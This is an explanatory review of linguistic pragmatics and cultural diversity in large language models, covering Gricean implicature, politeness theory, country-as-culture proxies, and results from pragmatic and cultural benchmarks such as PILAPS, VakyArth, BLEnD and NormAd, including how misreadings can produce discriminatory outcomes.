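# Pragmatics and cultural diversity in large language models, and the risk of discriminatory outputs

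## What pragmatics, culture and discrimination mean for a language model

Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies how listeners use context to work out what a speaker means. A large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue or answer text, has much the same task. People use these models to get advice, draft letters and sort job applications. But people phrase requests, refusals and claims about themselves differently depending on their language, dialect and culture. A model that has learned one community's habits best may misinterpret another's, and the result can range from an awkward reply to an unfair decision about somebody's job.

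Pragmatic competence is the ability to use context as well as words to understand what a speaker means and to speak appropriately. *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys the tests that researchers have built for this ability. It lists implicature, speech acts, deixis and the social side of language, including politeness, among the core phenomena of pragmatics.

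### Meaning beyond the words

An implicature is a meaning that a speaker conveys without stating it. The philosopher Paul Grice introduced the term, and his *Logic and Conversation* (1975) gave the example that textbooks still use. A man standing by a stranded car says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The man concludes that the garage is open and has petrol to sell, although the passer-by said neither, because otherwise the answer would be pointless.

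Grice explained this step with a cooperative principle, under which listeners assume that a speaker contributes what the shared purpose of the conversation calls for at that moment. He divided the principle into four maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more (quantity), assert nothing they believe is false or have no evidence for (quality), stay relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner).

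The reasoning is easiest to see when somebody openly breaks a maxim. Grice imagined a teacher whose testimonial for a pupil applying for a philosophy job mentions only the pupil's excellent English and regular attendance. The reader can reason that the teacher knows the pupil, so he does not lack information, and that he took the trouble to write, so he is not refusing to help. The teacher also knows that the reader wants more than this. He must therefore be conveying something he would rather not write down, namely that the pupil is no good at philosophy.

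A speaker can cancel an implicature. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) points out, the passer-by can add that he does not know whether the garage is open, which removes the inference without contradicting what he said. On Grice's account, the hearer needs the words, the maxims, the context and some background facts to draw the inference, and each party must be able to assume that the other has them too. If teachers in some country wrote two-line testimonials for everybody, the same letter would no longer imply that the pupil is bad at philosophy.

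Critics say the maxims are too loose to predict every case, and Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson have argued that the maxims follow from a more general theory of relevance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the two accounts as compatible. The dispute matters less than it might seem for testing a model, because on either account the hearer needs facts that are not in the sentence.

A speech act is what an utterance does, whatever its grammatical form. The idea comes from the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle. Someone on a crowded underground train who says "You're standing on my foot" is stating a fact, and is almost certainly also asking the other passenger to move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* uses this case to separate an utterance's content, which is what the words literally say, from its force, which is what the speaker is doing with them.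 The same content can have different forces, so "You'll be more punctual in the future" may be a prediction, an order or a threat. Grammar gives only a hint of the force. *Classic Speech Act Theoretic Approaches* opens by contrasting "Open the window", which makes a request directly, with "Can you open the window?", which makes the same request through a question about ability. Replying only "Yes, I can" would answer the question accurately but leave the request unmet.

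Deixis concerns words such as "here", "you" and "tomorrow", whose reference depends on who is speaking, where and when. Answering "Are the banks open tomorrow?" requires a date and a country. A person standing next to the speaker knows both, but a language model has only what the text and the surrounding software supply. If the country is missing and the model assumes the American calendar, a user in Jakarta gets a fluent answer about American bank holidays.

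### Politeness and the charge of Western bias

Grice mentioned that maxims such as "Be polite" could generate implicatures too, and then left them alone. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson took up the subject in 1978 and again in 1987, in what remains the best-known theory of politeness. Its central notion is face, a person's public self-image. Negative face is the wish for freedom of action and freedom from imposition; positive face is the wish for approval. Requests, orders, offers and even thanks can threaten one or the other, so speakers soften them. "Sorry to bother you, but could you possibly lend me a pen?" protects the hearer's negative face. "You always have the good pens, can I borrow one?" works on the positive side. Brown and Levinson expressed the weight of a threat as a sum,

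W = D + P + R,

where D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how large an imposition the act counts as in that culture. The heavier the threat, the more softening it calls for, up to the point where the speaker keeps quiet.

Two Japanese linguists, Yoshiko Matsumoto and Sachiko Ide, objected that Brown and Levinson's theory treats a Western idea of the person, an individual guarding private territory, as universal. Pizziconi's *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language* sets out their evidence. Even in a sentence that threatens nobody's face, such as "today is Saturday", a Japanese speaker must choose between *da*, *desu* and *degozaimasu*, depending on how speaker and hearer stand to each other. The greeting *doozo yoroshiku onegai shimasu* is polite even though it literally asks the hearer to treat the speaker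 favourably, which is an imposition. Ide concluded that much politeness consists in observing what role and rank require, which she called discernment, and that Brown and Levinson had described only the strategic part.

Pizziconi grants that honorifics appear where no threat exists, but denies that the rest of the argument follows. She argues that Japanese speakers also protect territory and seek approval, and that cultures differ in what counts as a loss of face and in how openly people must attend to it. She faults Brown and Levinson for neglecting R, the term that captures much of the cultural difference. The British linguist Geoffrey Leech reached a similar position by comparing Chinese, Japanese, Korean and English. He proposed that polite speakers everywhere place a high value on what relates to the other person and a low value on what relates to themselves, with the first constraint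 the stronger. He concluded that Eastern and Western politeness differ only in degree and setting.

The universalists have the stronger case on general motives. But a language model has to learn the local settings, and English text is a poor source for the ones that apply in Tokyo or Tehran. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that systems trained mainly on English tend to default to Anglophone directness, and that frontier models fell more than 40% short of native speakers where Persian etiquette calls for *taarof*, a ritual of offers and refusals that neither side takes literally.

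### Language, dialect, register and culture

Language, dialect, standard variety and register are easy to confuse. A language, such as English or Japanese, comes in dialects, which belong to regions or social groups and have their own rules. In African American English (AAE), for example, "she be working" means that she works habitually, and a reader who takes it for a faulty "she is working" misses that meaning. The standard variety is the dialect that schools and institutions favour. A register is the way of speaking that suits a situation, so one person uses several in a day. The three endings of "today is Saturday" differ in something close to register. Matsumoto, Ide and Pizziconi all discuss the standard variety of Tokyo, so even the argument over Japanese politeness concerned a single dialect.

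Culture is harder to define, and a count in 1952 found 164 definitions. Here it means the habits, values and expectations that a group shares, which do not always match language boundaries. Arabic-speaking communities in Morocco, Iraq and Michigan share a written standard but differ in many other ways. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examines 20 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and criticises one of them for equating Arabic with "Middle Eastern culture". It also finds that most of the prominent benchmarks treat culture either as facts to recall, such as foods and holidays, or as attitudes to survey. Anthropologists tend to study culture as something people do with one another in particular situations, which is also where pragmatics operates. A model may be able to give the date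 of a festival but not to decline an invitation to it appropriately.

Even when a user gives no hint of where they come from, a model's response has to be based on some culture's habits. That culture is the model's cultural default.

### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

Most research on the cultural behaviour of models uses country as a proxy for culture. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025), a study of how GPT-4 reasons about social norms in film stories, calls it the most common proxy in language-technology research, and uses it too. There are decent reasons for this, since schools, laws and broadcasters have tended to stop at borders, and so have the statistics that researchers might compare with a model's answers. *CuBEs* (2026), a set of behavioural tests, used countries to match global distribution patterns. Other justifications are weaker. *InsideOut* (2025) represented ten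 cultures with two countries drawn at random from each of five continents, including Papua New Guinea, where people speak more than 800 languages. It defended using countries this way largely by citing earlier papers that had done the same.

Country works as a proxy for culture only if people within a country resemble one another and people in different countries differ (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016). *Does Country Equate with Culture?* tested both conditions against 558 studies that had used the questionnaire scheme of Geert Hofstede, whose national scores for values such as individualism have shaped this research since 1980. About 80% of the variation in values lay within countries. The share between countries ranged from 16.6% for individualism to 20.8% for power distance, which is roughly the acceptance of unequal rank.

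A little arithmetic shows how weak a guide that is to any one person. Write the between-country share as

ρ² = σ²(between) / [σ²(between) + σ²(within)] ≈ 0.2,

and assume that both kinds of variation follow a bell curve. Pick two countries at random and one person at random from each. The country averages then put the two people in the right order with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is about 65%. A coin manages 50%.

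Borders also cut across older communities. Britain created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience. Taras and colleagues suggest that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions or social classes than of countries. *CuBEs* acknowledges that a national baseline can hide differences of class, gender, religion and ethnicity. Recruitment can complicate matters further, as the annotators in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* identified with the cultures they judged but lived in English-speaking countries.

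The 80% figure covers only values self-reported on questionnaires, and some of the variation within a country comes from personality or noise in the answers, which redrawing cultural boundaries would not remove. Conventions may also be more uniform than values. Two Japanese speakers who disagree about hierarchy will probably still use the same greeting. A user's country is therefore a tolerable basis for a first guess about which formula or calendar applies, but a bad one for guessing what that user believes.

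Language models add a further complication because the text they receive often names the country. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) notes that the name can pull a model's output towards the attitudes that surveys have measured in that country, or towards what people say about it. These two can differ, since human raters agree with one another about national character but diverge from the population's average traits. AlKhamissi and colleagues would keep the nation as one layer of description alongside local, diasporic and transnational ties. That seems right, though it makes a test more work to build.

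### How developers build a model

Tokenisation splits text into pieces called tokens before a model processes it. A common English word usually becomes one token, while a rarer word, or a word in a language with little text online, may become several. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, adjusting its internal parameters, often many billions of numbers, when it predicts badly. Instruction tuning continues the training on examples of instructions paired with good answers. In preference training, people compare answers, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind people chose, often using a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices.

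The finished model receives a prompt, which is all the text it has to work from, including any instructions a company has placed before the user's words. As the model processes the prompt, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called internal activations, which researchers can record and alter.

*Why AI Is WEIRD and Should Not Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2024) attributes a model's knowledge mainly to pretraining, and its preferences and use of that knowledge to later training stages. A model may therefore get a local custom wrong because the custom rarely appeared in its pretraining text, or because later training taught it to answer in the manner of another community, and these two problems have different remedies.

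### Harm and discrimination

An allocative harm occurs when a person is unfairly denied a job, a loan or some other good. A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some groups than for others. For example, Mihalcea and colleagues imagine a school administrator in Canada whose teaching software works well for pupils writing in English but misunderstands those writing in the local French dialect. A representational harm occurs when a system stereotypes or demeans a group, or leaves it out. In another of their examples, a woman who sells African bath sponges searches for pictures of sponges and finds only one in a hundred that looks like hers.

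*Fairness in Language Models Beyond English* (2023) uses only two categories, allocational and representational harms, and counts poor performance in languages with few resources as an allocational harm. A separate category for poor service is still useful, because a user can get worse answers for years without anyone making a decision about them.

Discrimination, in the ordinary sense, can be direct or indirect. It is direct when somebody treats a person worse because of a characteristic such as race, sex or religion, as when a recruiter discards applications from one ethnic group. It is indirect when a rule that applies to everybody puts a particular group at a disadvantage without a good enough justification. For example, a height requirement for office clerks would exclude more women than men and have nothing to do with the work. Indirect discrimination doesn't require ill will or any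 mention of the group. Legal definitions of both are more exact, and the tests vary from place to place.

### An invented example: the modest applicant

In a hypothetical case, a company uses a language model to score written applications for a laboratory technician job. Asked how strong her technical skills are, a woman who has run a laboratory for nine years answers, "I still have a great deal to learn, and my colleagues deserve the credit for what we achieved." Competent people where she comes from answer this way, and Leech's principle of placing a low value on one's own side describes the habit well. The model scores her skills at two out of ten, below the six she needs for an interview.

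The cultural assumption is that a capable applicant will list her successes. It may have come from the applications and careers advice in the model's training text. The pragmatic error is to reason from this assumption that she has no strengths, since she knows the reader wants to hear about them and names none. The inference about the philosophy pupil has the same form, but Grice's argument needed a convention that writer and reader shared, and here they do not share it. The lost interview is a discriminatory outcome if equally able people from her community lose interviews more often than others do. It is an allocative harm, and the discrimination is indirect because the company applied the same scoring to everyone.

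Probabilities make the role of the assumption clearer. How much a modest answer ought to count against an applicant depends on how often strong applicants give one:

odds(weak | modest) = odds(weak) × P(modest | weak) / P(modest | strong).

Suppose that half of all applicants are weak. In the community that supplied most of the training text, 50% of weak applicants and 10% of strong ones write modestly, so a modest answer raises the chance that its writer is weak from 50% to 83%. In the applicant's own community, the figures are 90% and 80%, so a modest answer raises that chance only to 53%. A language model can make the mistake of applying one community's frequencies to another without doing this calculation explicitly.

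Teaching the model her community's convention would correct its interpretation but might not change the outcome. If the company had told the model to reward confident self-presentation, it would still mark the applicant down even if it understood her perfectly, and the question would then be whether a laboratory technician needs to be good at self-promotion. A model can also paraphrase a passage in AAE accurately and still recommend its writer for a less prestigious job, a pattern researchers call dialect prejudice. Conversely, a model that misreads every group's irony equally often has poor comprehension but has not discriminated against anyone.

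## Testing whether a model understands what speakers mean

The technician in the invented example lost an interview because a model misread modesty as weakness. Researchers test for such mistakes by giving a model an utterance in context, asking what the speaker meant, and comparing the answer with the one people from the speaker's community would give.

The early tests were mostly in English. *PUB* (Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) contains 28,000 multiple-choice questions on implicature, deixis, reference and presupposition (what an utterance takes for granted). Three people answered a sample of 100 questions from each of its 14 tasks and did noticeably better than the models of the time, which included Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. *MultiPragEval* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which followed a few months later, has 300 questions about Grice's maxims in each of English, German, Korean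 and Chinese. Claude 3 Opus scored highest in all four languages. Such coverage was unusual. Ma and colleagues found that only 11 of the 57 resources they surveyed included any language besides English.

### Choosing and writing the questions

A model can be good with metaphors and bad with jokes, so test designers have to decide which phenomena to cover. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, November 2026) covers eight: coherence, deceit, humour, indirect speech, irony, flouted maxims, metaphor and indirect answers to yes-or-no questions. It has 1,886 questions, half in English and half in Mandarin. *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) covers deixis, speech acts, implicature, coherence and social matters such as kinship terms, with 578 items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

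It helps to include some questions with no hidden meaning, as Park and colleagues did, because otherwise a model that interprets everything as ironic could score well. These questions also show whether the model understands the language. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, asked GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 literal questions in 12 languages, such as who had deceived whom in a short sentence. People scored between 94% and 98%. The three models scored between 51% and 59% in Japanese, so a low score on Japanese irony would be weak evidence about their grasp of irony.

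Translating English questions is the quickest way to get questions in a new language, but it often ruins them. Brglez and Vintar (2025), in *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice*, found how often this happens when they translated two existing tests into Slovene. In one English item, a famous French mime has died, and the correct punchline is the doctor's remark that "He went quietly." The joke depends on "quietly" meaning both peacefully and without noise, and the Slovene word doesn't have both senses. They replaced it with a joke in which a circus sacks two clowns for theft and a spokeswoman reports that the pair left *brez cirkusa*, literally "without the circus" and idiomatically "without a fuss". In another item, a mother calls her son's new girlfriend "100% polyester". In the Slovene version, she says the girl is playing blind mice, a local idiom for insincerity.

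If the Slovene translators had kept the reference to polyester, the question would not have measured the model's grasp of Slovene. A wrong answer might have meant only that the model didn't recognise a phrase no Slovene uses, and a right one that it recognised the original English phrase. Translation from Korean had damaged the English questions in *MultiPragEval* in the same way. In one of them, Emily describes a forest holiday as "so green", and a wrong option says she is disappointed at visiting "a forest beach instead of a beach". The Slovene translators sometimes had to machine-translate the other language versions to find out what a question was about.

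Cultural adaptation preserves what an utterance does while changing details such as names, places and idioms where necessary. For the 165 written scenarios in PILAPS, three language models each drafted a Mandarin version of every question. Annotators rated the drafts from one to five for fluency, for keeping the meaning, and for keeping the wrong answers wrong in the same way, then revised the best one. They dropped five jokes whose puns would not work in Mandarin. Two annotators' ratings fell within one point of each other 97.4% of the time, which is a lenient standard on a five-point scale. Cao and colleagues did not test the three models that wrote the drafts.

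The alternative is to write questions from scratch in each language. Four native speakers, one per language, did this for VakyArth, mixing in English as people do when they type, and the team discarded questions that could be answered from surface cues. Scores are harder to compare across languages this way, because a low Tamil score might just mean that the Tamil author wrote harder questions. Adapted questions come in matched pairs, which solves that problem, but they cover only what the English author thought to ask, so they would have missed the Tamil farewell described below.

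### Wrong answers and native speakers

The wrong options need as much care as the right one. In a question from PILAPS, Mark tells Tom that he is ready to go home, Tom says that he has only just arrived, and Mark replies that this is perfect timing. Mark means that Tom can now take him home. One wrong option is the literal reading, that Mark is pleased at the coincidence. Another gives the wrong hidden meaning, that Mark is hinting Tom should have come earlier. A third, that Mark is congratulating Tom on arriving in time, only picks up words from the scene. Some questions also offer an answer unrelated to what the speaker wanted. The test-makers labelled the options in advance, so they can count how often a model makes each kind of mistake.

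A test also needs a score from native speakers for comparison, because they often get questions wrong too. At the University of Cambridge, ten English and ten Mandarin speakers answered the 60 hardest PILAPS questions in their own language. The English speakers got 76.7% right and the Mandarin speakers 82.5%. In Slovenia, Brglez and Vintar collected 57 sets of answers from volunteers, who averaged about 85% overall but only 67% or 68% where the speaker had broken the maxim of manner by being obscure. Without that comparison, a model's 68% on those questions could be mistaken for a serious weakness.

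Some of the human "errors" are probably reasonable readings that the question's writer didn't consider. This matters more when nobody has checked the answers against those of native speakers. Singh and colleagues report no native-speaker score for VakyArth, so its answer key depends on one writer per language and a review by the team.

### What PILAPS found

The benchmark has three parts: the 165 written scenarios in each language, 718 brief exchanges in which a question gets an indirect answer that means yes or no, and 60 extended dialogues. The dialogues come from two television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* for English and *My Own Swordsman* for Mandarin. Cao and colleagues gave eight models a plain instruction to choose an answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The first two columns are averages over all eleven tasks, and the last two are averages over humour, irony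 and flouted maxims in the extended dialogues.

| | English, all | Mandarin, all | English dialogue | Mandarin dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 93.5 | 92.9 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.2 | 86.2 | 70.6 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.2 | 75.3 | 50.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.8 | 54.3 | 40.6 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0 | 62.3 | 39.4 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 59.1 | 41.1 | 36.7 |
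| Llama-3-8B | 53.0 | 41.9 | 35.0 | 25.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.1 | 36.3 | 32.8 | 28.9 |
| Native speakers | – | – | 76.7 | 82.5 |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is the most important result for anyone choosing a model. Gemini-3.5-Flash beats Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, by 42 points in English and 57 in Mandarin. With gaps this wide, an average over the eight models describes none of them well. Random choice would score about 23% on the dialogue questions, and Llama-3.3-70B does no better than that in Mandarin despite its size.

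Every model did worse on extended dialogue than on written scenarios. On the three phenomena that both parts cover, the average score fell from 65.1% to 49.6% in English and from 60.8% to 47.9% in Mandarin. This may be because the dialogues spread the clues over several turns. But the native speakers answered only the dialogue questions, so it is unclear how much their scores would have dropped between the two parts.

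Gemini scored above the native-speaker average in both languages. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still reports, based on *PUB*, that models score well below humans on pragmatics. That is true of six of the eight models here, but not of Gemini, and it is barely true of DeepSeek in Mandarin.

Gemini's lead rests on 60 questions and ten people per language, which is a reason for caution. Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names and condensed the scenes but kept the broadcast dialogue, and scripts of popular comedies are widely available online. A model trained on the original punchline has an advantage on the humour questions, though so does a student who has seen the episode. The best available score is probably higher, however, because the researchers switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning, and Flash is one of Google's faster and cheaper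 models.

Results for other leading models support the same conclusion. Brglez and Vintar found in October 2025 that GPT-5 scored 99% on Slovene irony, metaphor and humour. On the Slovene version of the maxims test it scored 81% or 82%, depending on the language of the instructions, just under the volunteers' 85%. The open models they tried scored between 43% and 79%. They note that Claude 3 Opus had reached 85% in English and 87% in Korean on the maxims test in 2024, so progress on that test may have been modest. Many of the Slovene questions still resemble the English originals, which the models may have seen in training.

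The language results also call for caution. Cao and colleagues report that models developed mainly in an English-language setting fell from 66.1% in English to 56.3% in Mandarin, while Chinese-developed models rose from 67.4% to 70.7%. They left out one model at a time to check that no single model was responsible, but three of the four English-origin models are Llamas. Those three fell by almost 13 points on average, while Gemini fell by less than one. The drop seems specific to Llama, whose third generation had only about 8% multilingual text in its pretraining data.

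### Literal mistakes and reasoning prompts

The models' errors were usually literal interpretations, which made up 79% of errors on the English scenarios and 66% on the Mandarin ones. In extended dialogue the share fell to about half, but it was still higher than the native speakers' share for every phenomenon in both languages. The widest gap was in Mandarin irony, where literal interpretations made up 76% of the models' errors and 15% of native speakers' errors (three of only 20).

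Cao and colleagues tested whether two other prompts would improve accuracy. A chain-of-thought prompt tells the model to reason step by step before it answers, and a theory-of-mind prompt tells it to first describe what the speaker thinks, feels or wants. Averaged over all the models and both languages, accuracy was 65.1% with the plain prompt, 65.7% with the chain-of-thought prompt and 67.4% with the theory-of-mind prompt.

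Effects on individual models were larger than these averages, in both directions. The theory-of-mind prompt raised Llama-3.3-70B from 54.3% to 60.8% in Mandarin but lowered Gemini's score by one to two points in each language. On the English scenarios, the prompt also reduced the share of errors that were literal interpretations from 79% to 73%, whereas step-by-step reasoning raised it slightly, to 80%. Some of the answers that stopped being literal were still wrong in another way. The prompt is worth trying on a weaker model, with a test before and after.

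### Correcting for guessing

On the English questions, the eight models averaged 70.4% on the brief yes-or-no exchanges and 68.3% on flouted maxims in written scenarios. These averages are not directly comparable because the exchanges offer two options and the maxims questions offer four, so random guessing would score 50% on the first and 25% on the second.

Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest, with a chance c of being right. Its accuracy p is then

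p = k + (1 − k)c, which gives k = (p − c) / (1 − c).

For the brief exchanges, k = (0.704 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.41. For flouted maxims, k = (0.683 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.58. After the correction, the models appear to know the answer to about 58% of the maxims questions and 41% of the exchanges. This reverses the order of the raw scores and widens the gap from about 2 percentage points to 17.

The formula assumes blind guessing, but the literal errors show that models do not guess blindly. When a model doesn't know the answer, a tempting wrong option lowers its chance of being right below c, and the formula then underestimates k. Llama-3.3-70B got 10% on the Mandarin dialogue jokes, which have five options, and the correction turns this into −12.5%. The share of known answers can't be negative, so something in the wrong options probably led the model to choose them. The formula overestimates k when a model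 can rule out one or two options and then guesses among the rest. The correction is best used for comparing tasks with different numbers of options, with the raw scores published beside it.

### What VakyArth found

Singh and colleagues tested five models in September 2026, from Llama-3-8B to Command-A, which has 111 billion parameters. Gemma-4-31B did best overall and chose the right interpretation in 86% of the multiple-choice questions. It outperformed both Command-A and Sarvam-105B, a model with dedicated training on Indian languages.

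Some of the failures would cause trouble in ordinary conversation. A Hindi speaker invited to an event answers *dekhte hain, try karungi*, "let's see, I'll try". Native speakers understand this as a polite refusal, but the models predicted that she meant to come. An assistant that manages a guest list would list her as attending.

The Tamil farewell is even harder for an outsider. As guests leave, the mother of the house tells them to wet their hands and go, which is a conventional invitation to stay and eat. Three models interpreted this as sending the guests home to eat, and two as asking them to wash. Deixis also caused mistakes. In Hindi, *kal* means both "yesterday" and "tomorrow". Llama, Gemma and Command-A got the day wrong when they were told on a Monday about an interview *kal* and asked about it on the Tuesday.

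The wrong answers followed the pattern in PILAPS. When an item had a clearly literal wrong option, the models chose it in 59.1% of their errors, compared with the 33.3% expected from choosing randomly among three wrong options. Some of the errors may have come from trouble reading the questions, which were written in Latin letters, as many Indians type. Converting them to native scripts raised average accuracy from 70.6% to 76.5%.

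In a second format, natural language inference, the model must decide whether a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. Gemma's score fell from 86% to 43% in this format, or from 81% to 15% after the correction for guessing. Singh and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of the answer options, which had helped the models find the right interpretation.

The distribution of labels also partly explains the result. The right answer was "contradiction" in 57.5% of these items, so a program that always gave that answer would have beaten all five models. When the passage contradicted the claim, the models answered that it supported the claim 53.8% of the time, which is the error that literal reading would produce.

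Some of the labels are also debatable. In one question, a Punjabi speaker recalls an aunt telling them that they look thin, and the model must judge the claim that the aunt was mocking their health. The official answer is "contradiction", because elders say this out of concern. Singh and colleagues write that all five models took the remark as mockery, but their list of predictions shows that only Llama did and that the other four answered "neutral". A cautious person who had never met the aunt might also have answered "neutral". Scores for a single phenomenon in a single language are even less reliable, because many are based on about nine questions and one answer changes them by 11 points.

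### Why translation scores miss these errors

In the third VakyArth format, the models translated utterances into English. Developers usually score translations with an automatic metric because human raters are slow and expensive. Singh and colleagues used COMET, a neural network that scores a translation by comparing it with the source and a human reference. A translation tends to score well if it shares most of its content with the reference, so it can score well even when an error in one small word reverses what the speaker wants.

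In a Malayalam example, someone at the back gate of a station tells a friend to stay put and not come there. Qwen3-32B translated this as an instruction to come. The translation scored 0.78 on COMET, close to the scores of a little above 0.8 that good translations received in this test, but the human rater gave it one out of five. In a Punjabi example, the speaker warns against taking Surinder's advice because Surinder is a complete fool. Sarvam's English translation instead called the person who hadn't listened to Surinder a fool. It scored 0.76 on COMET, and the rater also gave it one out of five.

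Across 416 translations, COMET's scores still had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human ones, although each language had only one rater. The metric is therefore good enough to show that one model translates better than another, but it is poor at catching individual errors, such as a mistranslation that sends a friend to the wrong gate. Developers who want to catch these errors need a bilingual reader to check at least the refusals, instructions and words like *kal*.

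### Recognising a meaning and responding to it

Most of these results come from multiple-choice tests, and many researchers doubt that such tests measure conversational ability. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) repeats the objection that a model may pick the right option and still fail to respond appropriately on its own. The options make the task easier because one of them states the correct interpretation. When the woman says she'll try to come, her listener has to work out what she means without a list of possible meanings.

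Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested the objection by giving models the same items in two roles. As listeners, the models judged whether a sentence or answer was appropriate, and as speakers they had to produce the appropriate one. In a German task about choosing between words such as "the" and "a", Qwen3-14B was 56 points more accurate as a listener than as a speaker. Most of the smaller models were also more accurate as listeners. On this task, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right word every time but were 14 and 18 points less accurate as listeners, respectively.

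The objection is therefore strongest for small models, which can score well on multiple-choice questions but do poorly when they have to produce language themselves. However, the study did not test implicature, and filling a gap with one of two given words is very different from handling a refusal tactfully.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, had models explain replies in their own words instead of choosing from options. Each item gives two replies to the same remark. For example, a colleague who is asked whether he is going to the gym might admit that he has been slacking, or ask whether he ever does anything else on a Friday. The model explains what each reply is meant to achieve and why somebody would prefer it, and GPT-4.1 scores the explanation out of ten against a reference. Models with seven or eight billion parameters averaged about six after pretraining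 alone, and models that had also gone through preference training generally scored eight or more. GPT-4.1's scores correlated fairly well with human scores (0.65 to 0.85). But GPT-4o wrote the reference explanations, which people then checked, so the scores partly reflect similarity to another model's answers. The test also measures whether a model can explain a joke, which is a different skill from replying to one.

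Multiple choice is still a sensible first step, because it takes few resources to run and its errors are easy to classify. A small model that picks the literal reading even when the correct one is listed is unlikely to do better without the options. A model that passes should next be tested on something close to the task it will be used for. A developer could put the Hindi speaker's "I'll try" into a scheduling conversation, let the model act on it, and ask native speakers whether it did the right thing.

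## Testing whose values and habits a model assumes

Suppose a user asks what time to invite guests for dinner and doesn't say where she lives. A model that understands the question will still answer it using the customs of whichever culture it assumes by default. Researchers have tested for these defaults in three ways, and papers often use the phrase "cultural alignment" for all three.

A value survey records the opinions a model expresses, for example on how important God is. A knowledge test covers everyday facts about a place, such as what Australian schoolchildren snack on. A norm test describes something a person does and has the model predict whether people in a particular country would find it acceptable. A good result on one of these doesn't guarantee a good result on another. A model could correctly answer when Moroccan families eat dinner and still suggest a rude way to leave the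 table, and its answer about the importance of God has little to do with either.

### Everyday facts

BLEnD, first released in 2024, is a set of questions about daily life. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended it to 33 pairs of language and region, such as Tamil in Sri Lanka and Basque in the Basque Country, and ran a competition on it. Native speakers wrote the original questions without using search engines or language models. For each new region, five local people answered the questions in their own language. In the multiple-choice version, the four options represent different countries or regions, and the correct one is the answer that most local people gave.

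On the new regions, the best multiple-choice entry averaged 94.8%, and GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt averaged 92.7%. When systems had to write a short answer, the best average was only 59.5%, achieved by both plain GPT-4.1 and a system that supplied the newer GPT-5.2 with documents about each region.

Some of this 35-point drop comes from the marking. The organisers accepted only answers that matched a local person's answer after allowing for spelling and grammatical endings. They avoided looser matching because "croissant" and "cake" are similar in meaning but not equally typical of a French breakfast. This strict matching rejects good answers because of their wording. When one team had people mark its Persian answers, the score rose by 18 points.

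The language of the question also matters. GPT-4.1 scored 41% on questions about Ireland in Irish and 60% in English, so it had information about Ireland that it couldn't produce in Irish. On questions about France, it scored higher in French (79%) than in English (67%). It scored low on questions about Morocco in both languages, with 31% in Arabic and 43% in English.

A more important limitation of BLEnD here is that its questions name the place. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, point out that people don't begin their questions to a chatbot with "in Spain". A model can score 95% on such a test, which measures what it can retrieve when prompted with a place, and still give the American answer to every user who doesn't mention a country.

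### Judging what is acceptable

*NormAd* (2024) introduced a widely used norm test, whose corrected version has 2,615 short stories about etiquette from 75 countries. The model must answer yes, no or neither to whether a character's behaviour is acceptable. It sees each story with a specific rule of etiquette, with a country and a general value, or with a country alone. Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on the test in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*. The first three columns of the table give the percentage of correct answers. The last column is recalculated from their figures without the stories whose official answer is "neither".

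| | Rule | Country and value | Country only | Country only, without "neither" stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.8 | 71.5 | 65.3 | 93.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.5 | 62.6 | 55.9 | 80.0 |
| Five small open models (average) | 73.3 | 58.8 | 52.1 | 72.1 |

The last two columns differ because of how NormAd produced its 797 "neither" stories. It paired each story with a rule from a different part of the world, so that the rule has no bearing on the story. In one, a guest greets her host and thanks her before leaving, and the rule is about dressing neatly. "Neither" is a sensible answer when the model sees the rule. When the model sees only the word "Peru", the sensible answer is that thanking your host is fine, but NormAd counts that answer as a mistake.

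Given only the country name, Gemini judged none of these 797 stories correctly but got 94% of the others right. Its overall score of 65% therefore greatly understates its knowledge of local etiquette. GPT-5.6 Luna has a more genuine weakness, because it recognised 97% of the acceptable actions but only 62% of the breaches. A traveller who relied on it would sometimes be told that a blunder was fine. NormAd has no human score for judgments made with only the country name, so how well people would do is unknown.

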